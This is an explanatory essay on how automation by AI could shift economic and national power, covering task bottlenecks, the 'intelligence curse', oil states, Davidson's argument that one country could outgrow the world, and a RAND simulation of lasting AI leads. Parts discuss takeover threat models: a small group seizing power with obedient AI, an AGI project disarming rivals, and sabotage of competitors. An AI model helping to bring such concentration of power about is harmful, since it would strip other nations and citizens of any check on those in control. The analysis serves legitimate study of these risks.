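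Labour's share of income could fall or rise, depending on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, all income goes to capital, much as in Restrepo's model. But suppose 5 per cent of tasks always need a person, such as Jones and Tonetti's examples of helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Everything else becomes so abundant that its price collapses, and labour's share rises towards 100 per cent. Growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those few tasks, which is 0.5 per cent a year in the model. National power would then depend once more on how many capable people a country had.

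It would be hard to tell whether full or incomplete automation was coming. In a simulation based on the history of American private business, the two growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be at constant growth. In a second simulation, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. The economists treat the two simulations as extremes.

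Their estimate of past automation is shaky, as they acknowledge. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate for private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points. This uncertainty affects the dates but not the principle of weak links.

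Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that someone still has to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test, and that growth won't accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of such bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that disagreement about how seriously these bottlenecks limit growth largely explains why economists expect much less of AI than the people who build it do.

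Other recent papers differ on which links will last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that verification will. Even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, the remaining 1 per cent of human oversight limits how fast the rest can proceed. A country would then benefit from having many people who know enough to check an AI's output. But AI may also learn to do verification, probably fastest where a test gives a clear answer.

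*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) explains how tasks that still need people could stop being bottlenecks. People who do a new task produce the data that AI needs to learn it. If data from one task helps AI learn another, even slightly, all tasks are eventually automated in the model. Skilled people matter most while a task is new, so a country would have to keep moving them to newer tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

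*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that the gains from automation also depend on the order of tasks in a workflow, because handing work back and forth between people and AI is costly. Two countries where AI can do the same share of tasks could therefore get quite different gains from automating them.

Even where AI replaces people, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages. The model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a more cautious result, in which automation always raises output per worker but raises wages only if AI and labour are complements. Wages, labour's share and national output can all move differently. For relative power, the important measure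 is how much a country's people add to its strength compared with what other inputs add.

### Hardware, software and foreign owners

If AI removes every human bottleneck, physical capital may become the scarce input. In a model by Growiec and colleagues, production combines machines with the instructions that operate them, which can come from people or AI. In the long run, the shares of income going to labour and AI software both fall to zero, while the share going to physical capital, including computers and robots, rises to one. Software loses its share because firms can copy it on to whatever hardware exists. A country with factories, power stations and data centres might therefore end up stronger than one with slightly better AI models.

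How much a country gains from AI also depends on who owns the hardware. Growiec and colleagues include the possibility that foreigners own part of a country's capital and AI, in which case the profits go abroad. GDP doesn't subtract those profits, so a country full of foreign data centres could look strong while keeping little of the income. Some poor countries have grown by offering cheap labour. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports that the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI might undo that strategy and widen the gap between countries.

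### The intelligence curse

So far, human capital loses value because AI changes what it is worth. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments would then also let the stock of it run down. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes able to do most work more cheaply than people, so firms and governments stop hiring them.
2. Taxes on AI companies and the firms that use AI replace taxes on workers as the state's main source of income.
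3. States invest in people because people bring in revenue, and because they can vote out or overthrow rulers who neglect them.
4. As both reasons weaken, states spend less on schools, health and whatever else makes people productive.

Drago and Laine expect AI to replace junior office staff first, then more senior staff, up to executives. Weak links could slow or stop this well before the top. They also expect wages to collapse, citing a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whereas in Restrepo's model workers earn at least as much in total as before. But the curse doesn't require wages to collapse. If labour's share of income fell to a tenth, a government that taxed all income at the same rate would get only a tenth of its revenue from workers, however well they were paid.

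The shift in revenue would at least be easy to observe. *The Intelligence Curse* reports that corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and suggests watching for budgets that start to resemble those of oil states.

People have leverage over a state beyond the taxes they pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that states also depend on citizens for their security forces and legal systems, and that AI could replace people there too. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which an autonomous weapon might obey. This strengthens the case that rulers could safely neglect people, but it doesn't show that they would.

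### What oil states show

States that live on oil or minerals have already been able to neglect their people. Political scientists call them rentier states because much of their income is rent from a resource rather than taxes on citizens' work. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had long-serving autocrats, and both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

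Resource income can't explain that difference, since both countries had it. Eibl and Hertog think rulers invest in welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people under AI, because a state with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones could detect or defeat most revolts. They may be right, but then the worst outcomes depend on new tools of repression as well as on where the state gets its money.

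Some of the other examples are weaker. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion of minerals and widespread extreme poverty, but those minerals are still in the ground and the country has suffered years of war. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's health record.

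Norway is hard to reconcile with the resource curse. It gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, yet it ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which covers health, schooling and income. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 a person. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government that predates the oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but strong democracies did not. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, also cites Norway as evidence against the related claim that oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing.

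Norway's example is encouraging, but it has faced only part of the problem. About 70 per cent of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the government still has a strong financial interest in a skilled and healthy workforce. Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 per cent of its state revenue from oil, is closer to the situation that Drago and Laine describe. It is now trying to diversify, partly because oil won't last forever, whereas AI income need not run out. However, AI might make teaching and medicine cheaper, which oil never did, so a state could need less incentive to keep its people educated and healthy.

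### Voters, owners and rivals

Elections can keep governments interested in people who pay little tax. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work but many of whom vote. Drago and Laine accept that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, but they worry that it will weaken as people's economic importance declines. Even where democracy survives, voters might prefer cash to training. A government could then pay everyone a comfortable income, leaving citizens much better off than under the curse, while the country's stock of skills still declined.

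Wider ownership of capital would help with the same part of the problem. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital income that they can't sell, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital. They prefer taxing hardware to taxing software because they expect software's share of income to disappear. But capital can move, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a tax on AI could make a country less competitive and drive firms abroad. A country that rents foreign AI and owns few data centres would also have little to share out.

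Rivalry between states has often favoured investment in people. Industrial states needed educated workers and healthy soldiers, so those that neglected them risked falling behind. Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, a study by McInnes and colleagues, to argue that this effect depends on the technology of the day. Bronze was scarce, so Bronze Age armies relied on small elites in chariots. Iron could equip much of the population, and power spread more widely. If AI makes data centres more useful than schools for competing with other states, rivalry will push governments to invest in data centres.

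If country Q stopped investing in its people and their productivity fell by half, its loss would depend on how well AI could replace them. With perfect substitution, Q would lose the equivalent of 85 million workers out of 3,170 million, or less than 3 per cent of its effective labour. It would gain on its rival if the money it saved paid for more than 85 million extra AI worker-equivalents. Under the square-root rule, the loss would be 29 per cent, and if each AI worker needed one person, it would be half. The same fall in productivity in country P would reduce its effective labour by 22 per cent even with perfect substitution, because people make up so much more of it. The temptation to stop investing in people is therefore greatest for a state with a lot of AI and a small population.

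These calculations leave out the danger of cognitive dependence. Jones notes that when production is a chain, damage to one link can be very costly, so an enemy that disabled a dependent country's AI could halt much of its economy.

The time it takes to educate people is another reason for governments to keep investing in schools. A country can buy more compute within a few years, but a child who starts school in 2026 won't enter the workforce until about 2040. A state that keeps its schools open will have spent money it could have put into data centres if AI turns out to do everything. But if it closes them and important tasks still need people, it could take a generation to catch up with rivals that kept theirs open.

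## The argument that one country could outgrow all the others

Countries P and Q in the examples above each had a fixed amount of AI. But a country could also spend what its AI produces on more AI, which would produce still more, and a modest lead might then become an enormous one. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone.

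That country might then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". The obvious route to such an advantage is military, but Davidson considers an economic one. He calls his conclusions speculative and lightly held.

### How a lead could widen

In recent history, economic growth has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes don't change, so an economy eight times as large as another today will still be eight times as large in a century.

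AGI could change this by turning labour into something an economy can make. A country that doubles its output today can't buy twice as many adult workers, but with AGI and capable robots it could build the equivalent. This alone wouldn't raise the growth rate, because with unchanged technology, twice as many machines produce twice as much. The rate rises if some of the AI workers do research, so that a larger economy also improves its technology faster. Growth is then superexponential, meaning the percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger. In Restrepo's model, growth doesn't accelerate in this way as long as compute grows at a steady rate. In Davidson's model, output can be invested in more compute, so the rate can keep rising.

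Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years elapsed, and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so it doubles when the economy doubles in size. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 3 and 2. The leader initially grows at 3 per cent a year and the follower at 2 per cent.

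| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 33 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 |

Four months later, the leader's output would be infinite. That is impossible in a real economy, so the equation can describe only a period before physical limits slow growth.

The follower reaches an output of 3 after 16.7 years, and from then on it repeats the leader's history 16.7 years late. The lead in time stays constant, but the leader grows more and more in that time. Davidson makes the same point with slightly different numbers. An economy 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If output eventually doubled every two years, 14 years would be seven doublings, and the leader would produce 128 times as much as its rival. He thinks doubling times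 could ultimately fall to weeks.

The equation has no term for people. It also makes growth depend on a country's total output, although size has made little difference to prosperity in the post-war data that Shin mentions. Davidson claims that AGI would create a link between size and growth that hardly exists now, so the historical data neither refute nor support his claim.

Davidson also assumes that k is the same everywhere. If the follower turned its resources into growth 50 per cent more effectively than the leader, with a k of 0.015, both would start out growing at 3 per cent and the ratio would stay at 1.5. With an even higher k, the follower would overtake the leader. Ding and Mazarr would expect such differences, since they think countries vary widely in how well they use a new technology. Davidson's equation leaves them out, so it can't be used to judge whether they would be large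 enough to matter.

### Trade and the need for half the world

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument. The first is that countries that trade with each other may grow like a single large economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so its starting output can be set at 1 and the rest of the world's at 3. If every country gets AGI at the same time and the others trade among themselves but not with the United States, the American share falls to under 5 per cent after 30 years, using the same k of 0.01. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

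He thinks the United States could outgrow the rest of the world if it leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, he writes, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 per cent. Multiplying the current American share of 25 per cent by eight would give 200 per cent, so his footnote instead multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's. That ratio rises from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States about 73 per cent of world output. By the same method, China's share would rise from a fifth to two-thirds.

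The arithmetic is correct, but Britain is a weaker precedent than it looks. Another footnote shows that Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900, and about 280 of those 400 years came before the industrial revolution. The United States would need to triple its output relative to the rest of the world to reach half of world output. If the industrial part of Britain's rise was less than threefold, a similar rise would leave the United States short of half.

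A bloc might not need any such rise. Davidson says that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and gives these shares: 25 per cent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for the United Kingdom, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. These total 50.5 per cent, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left. Measured at purchasing power parity, the same countries produce well under half of world output. It is also far from obvious that they would act together on something this drastic.

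The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if the United States were cut off from ASML, it would have to rediscover much of what the company's engineers know. Davidson accepts that ending trade would be costly but thinks a leader might do it anyway. In his example, every country's output falls to a third, so the leader keeps the same majority of world output. The leader would make up the loss in about 19 months if output were doubling every year, compared with nearly half a century at today's doubling time of 30 years.

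This depends on the leader and the rest of the world losing the same proportion of their output. If a leader with 55 per cent of world output fell to a third of its previous output, while the rest of the world fell to half, the leader's share would drop to 45 per cent. Davidson thinks the leader would more likely decouple gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get a trade deal that still let it pull ahead. The threat only works if the leader would suffer no more than its partners.

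### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the third objection the most convincing. A leading country has to discover new technology, while others can copy it, which is usually easier. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting methods developed elsewhere. According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, other countries had begun to imitate Britain's industrial revolution by the late nineteenth century, and they grew faster than Britain while they caught up.

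AI has spread quickly so far. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more compute to answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon copied and improved on American training methods. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also collect its answers and train their own models on them. Chips and robots are harder to copy than text, but a rival can buy one and take it apart.

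A government could try to stop this, but it would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. A firm that sells robots to Brazil collects the full price, but what Brazilian engineers learn from the robots shrinks the home country's lead, a loss that falls mostly on the country rather than the firm. Blocking the sale makes the home country poorer but increases its share of future world output. Davidson doubts that the United States would block such sales consistently, because its companies compete fiercely and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. He can imagine two exceptions. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or the United States and its allies might extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. A bloc led by China could likewise restrict exports to outgrow the United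 States and its allies.

Davidson expects that most manufacturing would stay abroad even if the United States were well ahead in AI. AGI would make mental work abundant, and mental work is most useful when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might therefore direct German workers as they use German machines to build the first advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If one American company had a monopoly on the best AI, it could charge enough to take most of the profit. If several companies competed, the German firms might keep most of it. In either case, the German government could tax production in Germany.

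Countries that fell behind in AI would then still have some bargaining power, partly from their human capital. ASML keeps much of its most valuable knowledge in its engineers' heads and on computers with no internet connection, where an AI can't easily get at it. How long this bargaining power lasted would depend on how soon robots could replace the workers and AI could rediscover what the engineers know. Davidson says he doesn't know how fast technology would spread after AGI. RAND's simulation of an early AI lead quantifies that speed.

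His fourth objection is about precedent. If 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson offers several replies and finds two especially convincing. A shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second reply works well for a country but not for the alliance he considers most likely to try to outgrow the rest of the world. That alliance would have to rely on ideology or on promises that its members could somehow make binding.

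### A head start in research

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario AI 2027, thinks that Davidson overestimates how much other countries could copy. In the comments on the essay, he argued that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI researchers made one country's technology advance 100 times as fast, engineers elsewhere would still need months to understand each new product, and it would be obsolete before they finished. He added that spying would get harder, because fewer and fewer people in the leading country would know anything worth stealing.

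On this view, starting size matters much less than being first. Kokotajlo thinks that a six-month lead in AI-driven research could let China, or perhaps even Israel, outgrow the rest of the world, provided that nobody attacked the leading country or cut off its trade. In the Israeli example, he first gave Israel 5 per cent of the world's compute and the United States more than ten times as much, but conceded that the Americans would then catch up quickly. He kept the example by assuming that they would need six more months, and called the set-up unlikely.

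Davidson replied that the engineers in other countries would have AI too. European firms might rent it from competing American companies, or use Chinese systems that were somewhat behind. Kokotajlo answered that a system six months behind would be hopelessly uncompetitive at that pace, and that the leader would keep its best AI for itself. Davidson came to agree that the gap could be very large while research was accelerating. But he expects the acceleration to end eventually, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's.

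Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast factories and robots can multiply before that happens. Suppose a country has 5 per cent of the world's physical capital and a six-month lead, during which capital elsewhere doesn't grow. If the country's capital doubles every month, it grows 64-fold and reaches 77 per cent of the world total. If it doubles once a year, the country ends up with about 7 per cent. Davidson estimates that capital would double roughly once a year just after AGI, though he accepted in the exchange that it could double much faster once AI had improved further. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a far faster industrial take-off, using machinery that nobody has yet designed, at between 5 and 50 per cent.

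Kokotajlo also suggested that a leader who saw rivals catching up would sabotage them. Davidson called this possibly Kokotajlo's strongest argument. It is a good argument about how a lead might last, but a country that sabotages its rivals is no longer gaining power through growth alone.

### From a larger economy to domination

A country could produce almost everything in the world and still be unable to dominate a state with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised this objection with Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, he wrote, yet the United States can't impose its will on either, because both can threaten unbearable damage. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. He replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a technological lead, which might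 eventually let a country disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If so, output alone wouldn't give a country a decisive strategic advantage. It would also need a military breakthrough, which may not be possible.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a more direct route. If AI research accelerated enough, the first project to build AGI might soon be able to disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing similar AI. The note calls this speculative and points out that other states could react in time, perhaps by threatening war or withholding chipmaking parts until the leader shared its AI model. Smaller countries that control a step in chipmaking would have some power to prevent domination, but only if they used it early.

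Davidson's second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined. If countries claimed space in proportion to their economies, one with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of the new energy, and its relative position wouldn't change. But a country that was temporarily far ahead could make its lead permanent by claiming everything before its rivals caught up. Davidson leaves open whether the first country to arrive could take nearly everything.

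### Whether growth will accelerate at all

The argument so far assumes superexponential growth, but Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. The best recent evidence of their views comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which between October 2025 and February 2026 surveyed 69 economists, as well as AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, hardly more than the recent average of 2.4 per cent.

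Survey respondents also considered what would happen if, by 2030, AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks and matched them on cost and reliability. Their growth forecasts rose, but not by much.

| Median forecast of US growth, 2045–2049 | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% |
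| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists were much less sure about the rapid case. Their typical range for it was 1 to 7 per cent a year, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

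Economists gave the rapid case a 14 per cent chance on average, which may be too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI improved faster than both superforecasters and AI experts had expected. But even an economist certain of rapid progress would, on these figures, expect growth of only about 3.5 per cent. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about whether it will arrive.

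The survey has some weaknesses as evidence on this question. The economists who answered were younger and less often cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known names, though reweighting the answers by experience and continent made little difference. The rapid case also assumes less than Davidson does, since AI that beats people at most tasks may still leave the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti describe. The questions covered only the United States, and if AI raised growth by the same amount everywhere, no country would gain on any other. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports a more recent *Financial Times* poll in which 54 per cent of 94 economists expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to get significant growth from AI within ten years.

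Economic theory doesn't rule out explosive growth. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who found that growth could become hyperbolic if AI automated both production and research. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, get a similar result from a textbook growth model with unremarkable-looking numbers. But they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. For growth to explode, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on machine-made goods. AI would also have to speed up research enormously, firms would have to keep investing and finding buyers, and there could be no cyber disasters large enough to destroy much of the gain.

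Investment may be less dependable than the theory suggests. The macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) expected growth to continue for now but thought a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause of the next American recession. A fall in spending would interrupt the feedback loop, though a country that kept investing while its rivals stopped might gain on them.

Some economists take very fast growth seriously. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out three possible paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for an institute belonging to the AI company Anthropic. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's mental work and the American economy grows by 15 per cent a year. They present the paths as ways to compare assumptions and don't say which path is most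 likely.

A group of economists and AI researchers has bet on a similar figure. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and one other person have staked $240,000 against them. At those odds the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance above 20 per cent, so MacAskill's side need not think explosive growth is probable.

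These forecasts imply very different times to reach Davidson's threshold. Suppose the rest of the world grows by 2.5 per cent a year and only the United States gets a boost from AI. The United States would need about 113 years to go from a quarter of world output to half at the economists' 3.5 per cent, and about 41 years at the AI specialists' 5.3 per cent. At 15 per cent it would need less than ten years, provided that other countries didn't learn to grow that fast in the meantime.

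## A simulation of when an early AI lead becomes lasting

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, which he considered the best objection to his argument. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) combined copying and self-reinforcing growth in one model and ran it 4,000 times with different numbers. Each run begins with a first-mover advantage, a time-limited early lead in AI capability, use or infrastructure. Sytsma wanted to know when such a lead fades and when it becomes a decisive economic advantage, a lead that economic feedback keeps widening so the follower can't restore balance in time.

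The term is modelled on Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage but is weaker, since a country with a decisive economic advantage could still be unable to coerce anyone. It depends on whether the gap between countries is growing, not on how large the gap is. A country 10 per cent richer than its rival has a decisive economic advantage if its lead is self-reinforcing, while a country ten times as rich doesn't if its rival is catching up.

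### Four gaps between leader and follower

The model contains two economies, which can be countries or blocs. Both produce a single all-purpose good from capital, human labour and AGI, and AGI is a perfect substitute for people. Sytsma tracks four gaps between them:

- The technology gap (Δx) is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI.
- The deployment gap (Δz) is the difference in how much labour per person each economy gets by putting AI to work.
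- The hardware gap (Δh) is the difference in capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.
- The capital gap (Δκ) is the difference in other productive capital per person.

Each gap is a difference between natural logarithms, which turns ratios into sums. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The income gap is then

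Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the technology gap is 0.4, the deployment gap is 0.3, and the two economies have the same capital per person. The income gap is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the leader is 63 per cent richer. If the leader then builds up capital to match its higher productivity, the capital gap rises to 0.7, the income gap does too, and the leader is twice as rich.

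Hardware doesn't appear in this formula, but it limits how much AI a country can deploy. Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses DeepSeek to explain why gaps in technology, deployment and hardware should be treated separately. DeepSeek's R1 model appeared to match the best American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost, which suggests the technology gap can close. But a country that can build an excellent model may still lack the data centres to run it across its economy.

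Income here means output per person, so population still matters for national power. If the follower has four times as many people as the leader, a 100-fold gap in income per person is a 25-fold gap in total output.

### How the gaps change

Three equations give the yearly change in the technology, deployment and hardware gaps:

change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

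change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start. They widen the gaps at a fixed rate for 3 to 24 months, then fade away. After that, any change in the gaps comes from the other terms.

In the technology equation, λx measures how the technology gap affects its own growth. A negative value means followers copy the leader faster than the leader pulls away, and at −0.14 the gap halves about every five years. A positive value means better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster. The β term represents learning from deployment, in which a country that runs AI on real work collects data and experience that improve the AI. The term includes a minimum because a country learns only from the AI it runs, which can't exceed what its hardware allows.

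In the deployment equation, ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. Since λz is always negative, the deployment gap tends to shrink as the follower adopts AI and the leader runs out of new uses. The τ term acts as a brake when the leader plans more deployment than its hardware can support.

In the hardware equation, μ measures the extent to which extra income pays for extra hardware, and λh is the rate at which the follower catches up in building hardware.

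| Parameter | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Catch-up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Catch-up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Effect of better technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Reinvestment of income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
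| τ | Strength of the hardware brake | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Sytsma based the range for λz on how quickly smartphones spread and the range for λh on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from a few tenths of a per cent of output, roughly what the world now spends on cloud computing, to 10 per cent, a wartime-style mobilisation. There is no precedent for β and ρ, so Sytsma let them take any value from no effect to a dominant one.

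The simulation treats capital as either fast or slow. Fast capital adjusts immediately to productivity, so the capital and income gaps both always equal Δx + Δz. With slow capital, the capital gap moves toward the income gap at the rate old capital wears out, between 7 and 12 per cent a year. This delays the gain in income but can't stop a self-reinforcing technology gap from growing.

### Three routes to a widening gap

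The most direct route to a widening gap is self-improving AI, which the model represents as a positive λx. Researchers often call the extreme case an intelligence explosion. The leader's AI improves itself faster than followers can copy it, so the gap grows even if neither country learns anything from deployment.

Learning from deployment can have the same result when λx is negative. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces better AI, and if this loop is stronger than the tendency of both gaps to close, any lead grows. As long as hardware is plentiful, the condition is

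βρ > λxλz

λx and λz are both negative, so their product is positive. In an example that Sytsma calls a stable gap, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, and λx and λz are both −0.15. The loop's strength (βρ) is 0.08, which is greater than the resistance (λxλz) of 0.0225, so the lead would grow if the leader had all the hardware it wanted.

It doesn't have enough in this example, and that changes the outcome. When hardware is scarce, extra deployment has to wait for extra chips and power, which the leader buys with extra income. The gap then grows through reinvestment in hardware if

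βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With μ at 0.05 and λh at −0.15, the left side is 0.01 and the right side 0.015, so the lead shrinks. Solving the equations for these values shows that the gap takes about 30 years to halve once the faster adjustments are over. A lead that is temporary in Sytsma's sense can therefore outlast several governments.

Under the hardware condition, scarcity can also protect a leader, because a leader that reinvests enough of its income keeps adding data centres faster than a poorer rival can afford to. Sytsma thinks this could happen even if the underlying technology spread quite freely, and suggests that China's record of building infrastructure and deploying technology at scale might give it an advantage that didn't depend on having the best models.

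### The 4,000 runs

Sytsma ran the model 500 times in each of eight settings, which combined four lengths of head start with the two rules for capital. For each run, Sytsma drew every parameter at random from its range, with all values equally likely, and simulated the gaps over 20 years. Sytsma counted a run as convergent if its parameters implied a shrinking gap, and separately marked the divergent runs that reached a 100-fold income gap within the 20 years.

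| Head start | Capital | Converge | Diverge, below 100-fold | Reach 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
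| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converge in every setting. The length of the head start barely affects this share because the test for convergence uses only the feedback parameters. But a longer head start and fast capital each make extreme outcomes more common.

A 100-fold gap emerged in 2,024 runs, and 1,942 of them (96 per cent) included self-improving AI. Among the others, 80 got there through reinvestment in hardware and only two through learning from deployment. A run that starts to diverge through learning from deployment usually runs short of hardware before the gap reaches 100-fold, and then depends on reinvestment. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improving AI took as little as three years.

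To become 100 times as rich as a rival that started out equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years. If the leader grew by 15 per cent a year, the rate at stake in MacAskill's bet, and the follower by 2.5 per cent, the leader would end up ten times as rich after 20 years. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) found growth advantages of 25 percentage points or more by 2045, but only for economies where AI agents made up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce.

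In the divergent runs that fell short of a 100-fold gap, the leader finished only about 30 per cent richer on average. That is a growth difference of about 1.3 percentage points a year, which is common between countries even without AI. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still growing, but it is small enough that a government might reasonably not notice it.

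### Why the shares are not probabilities

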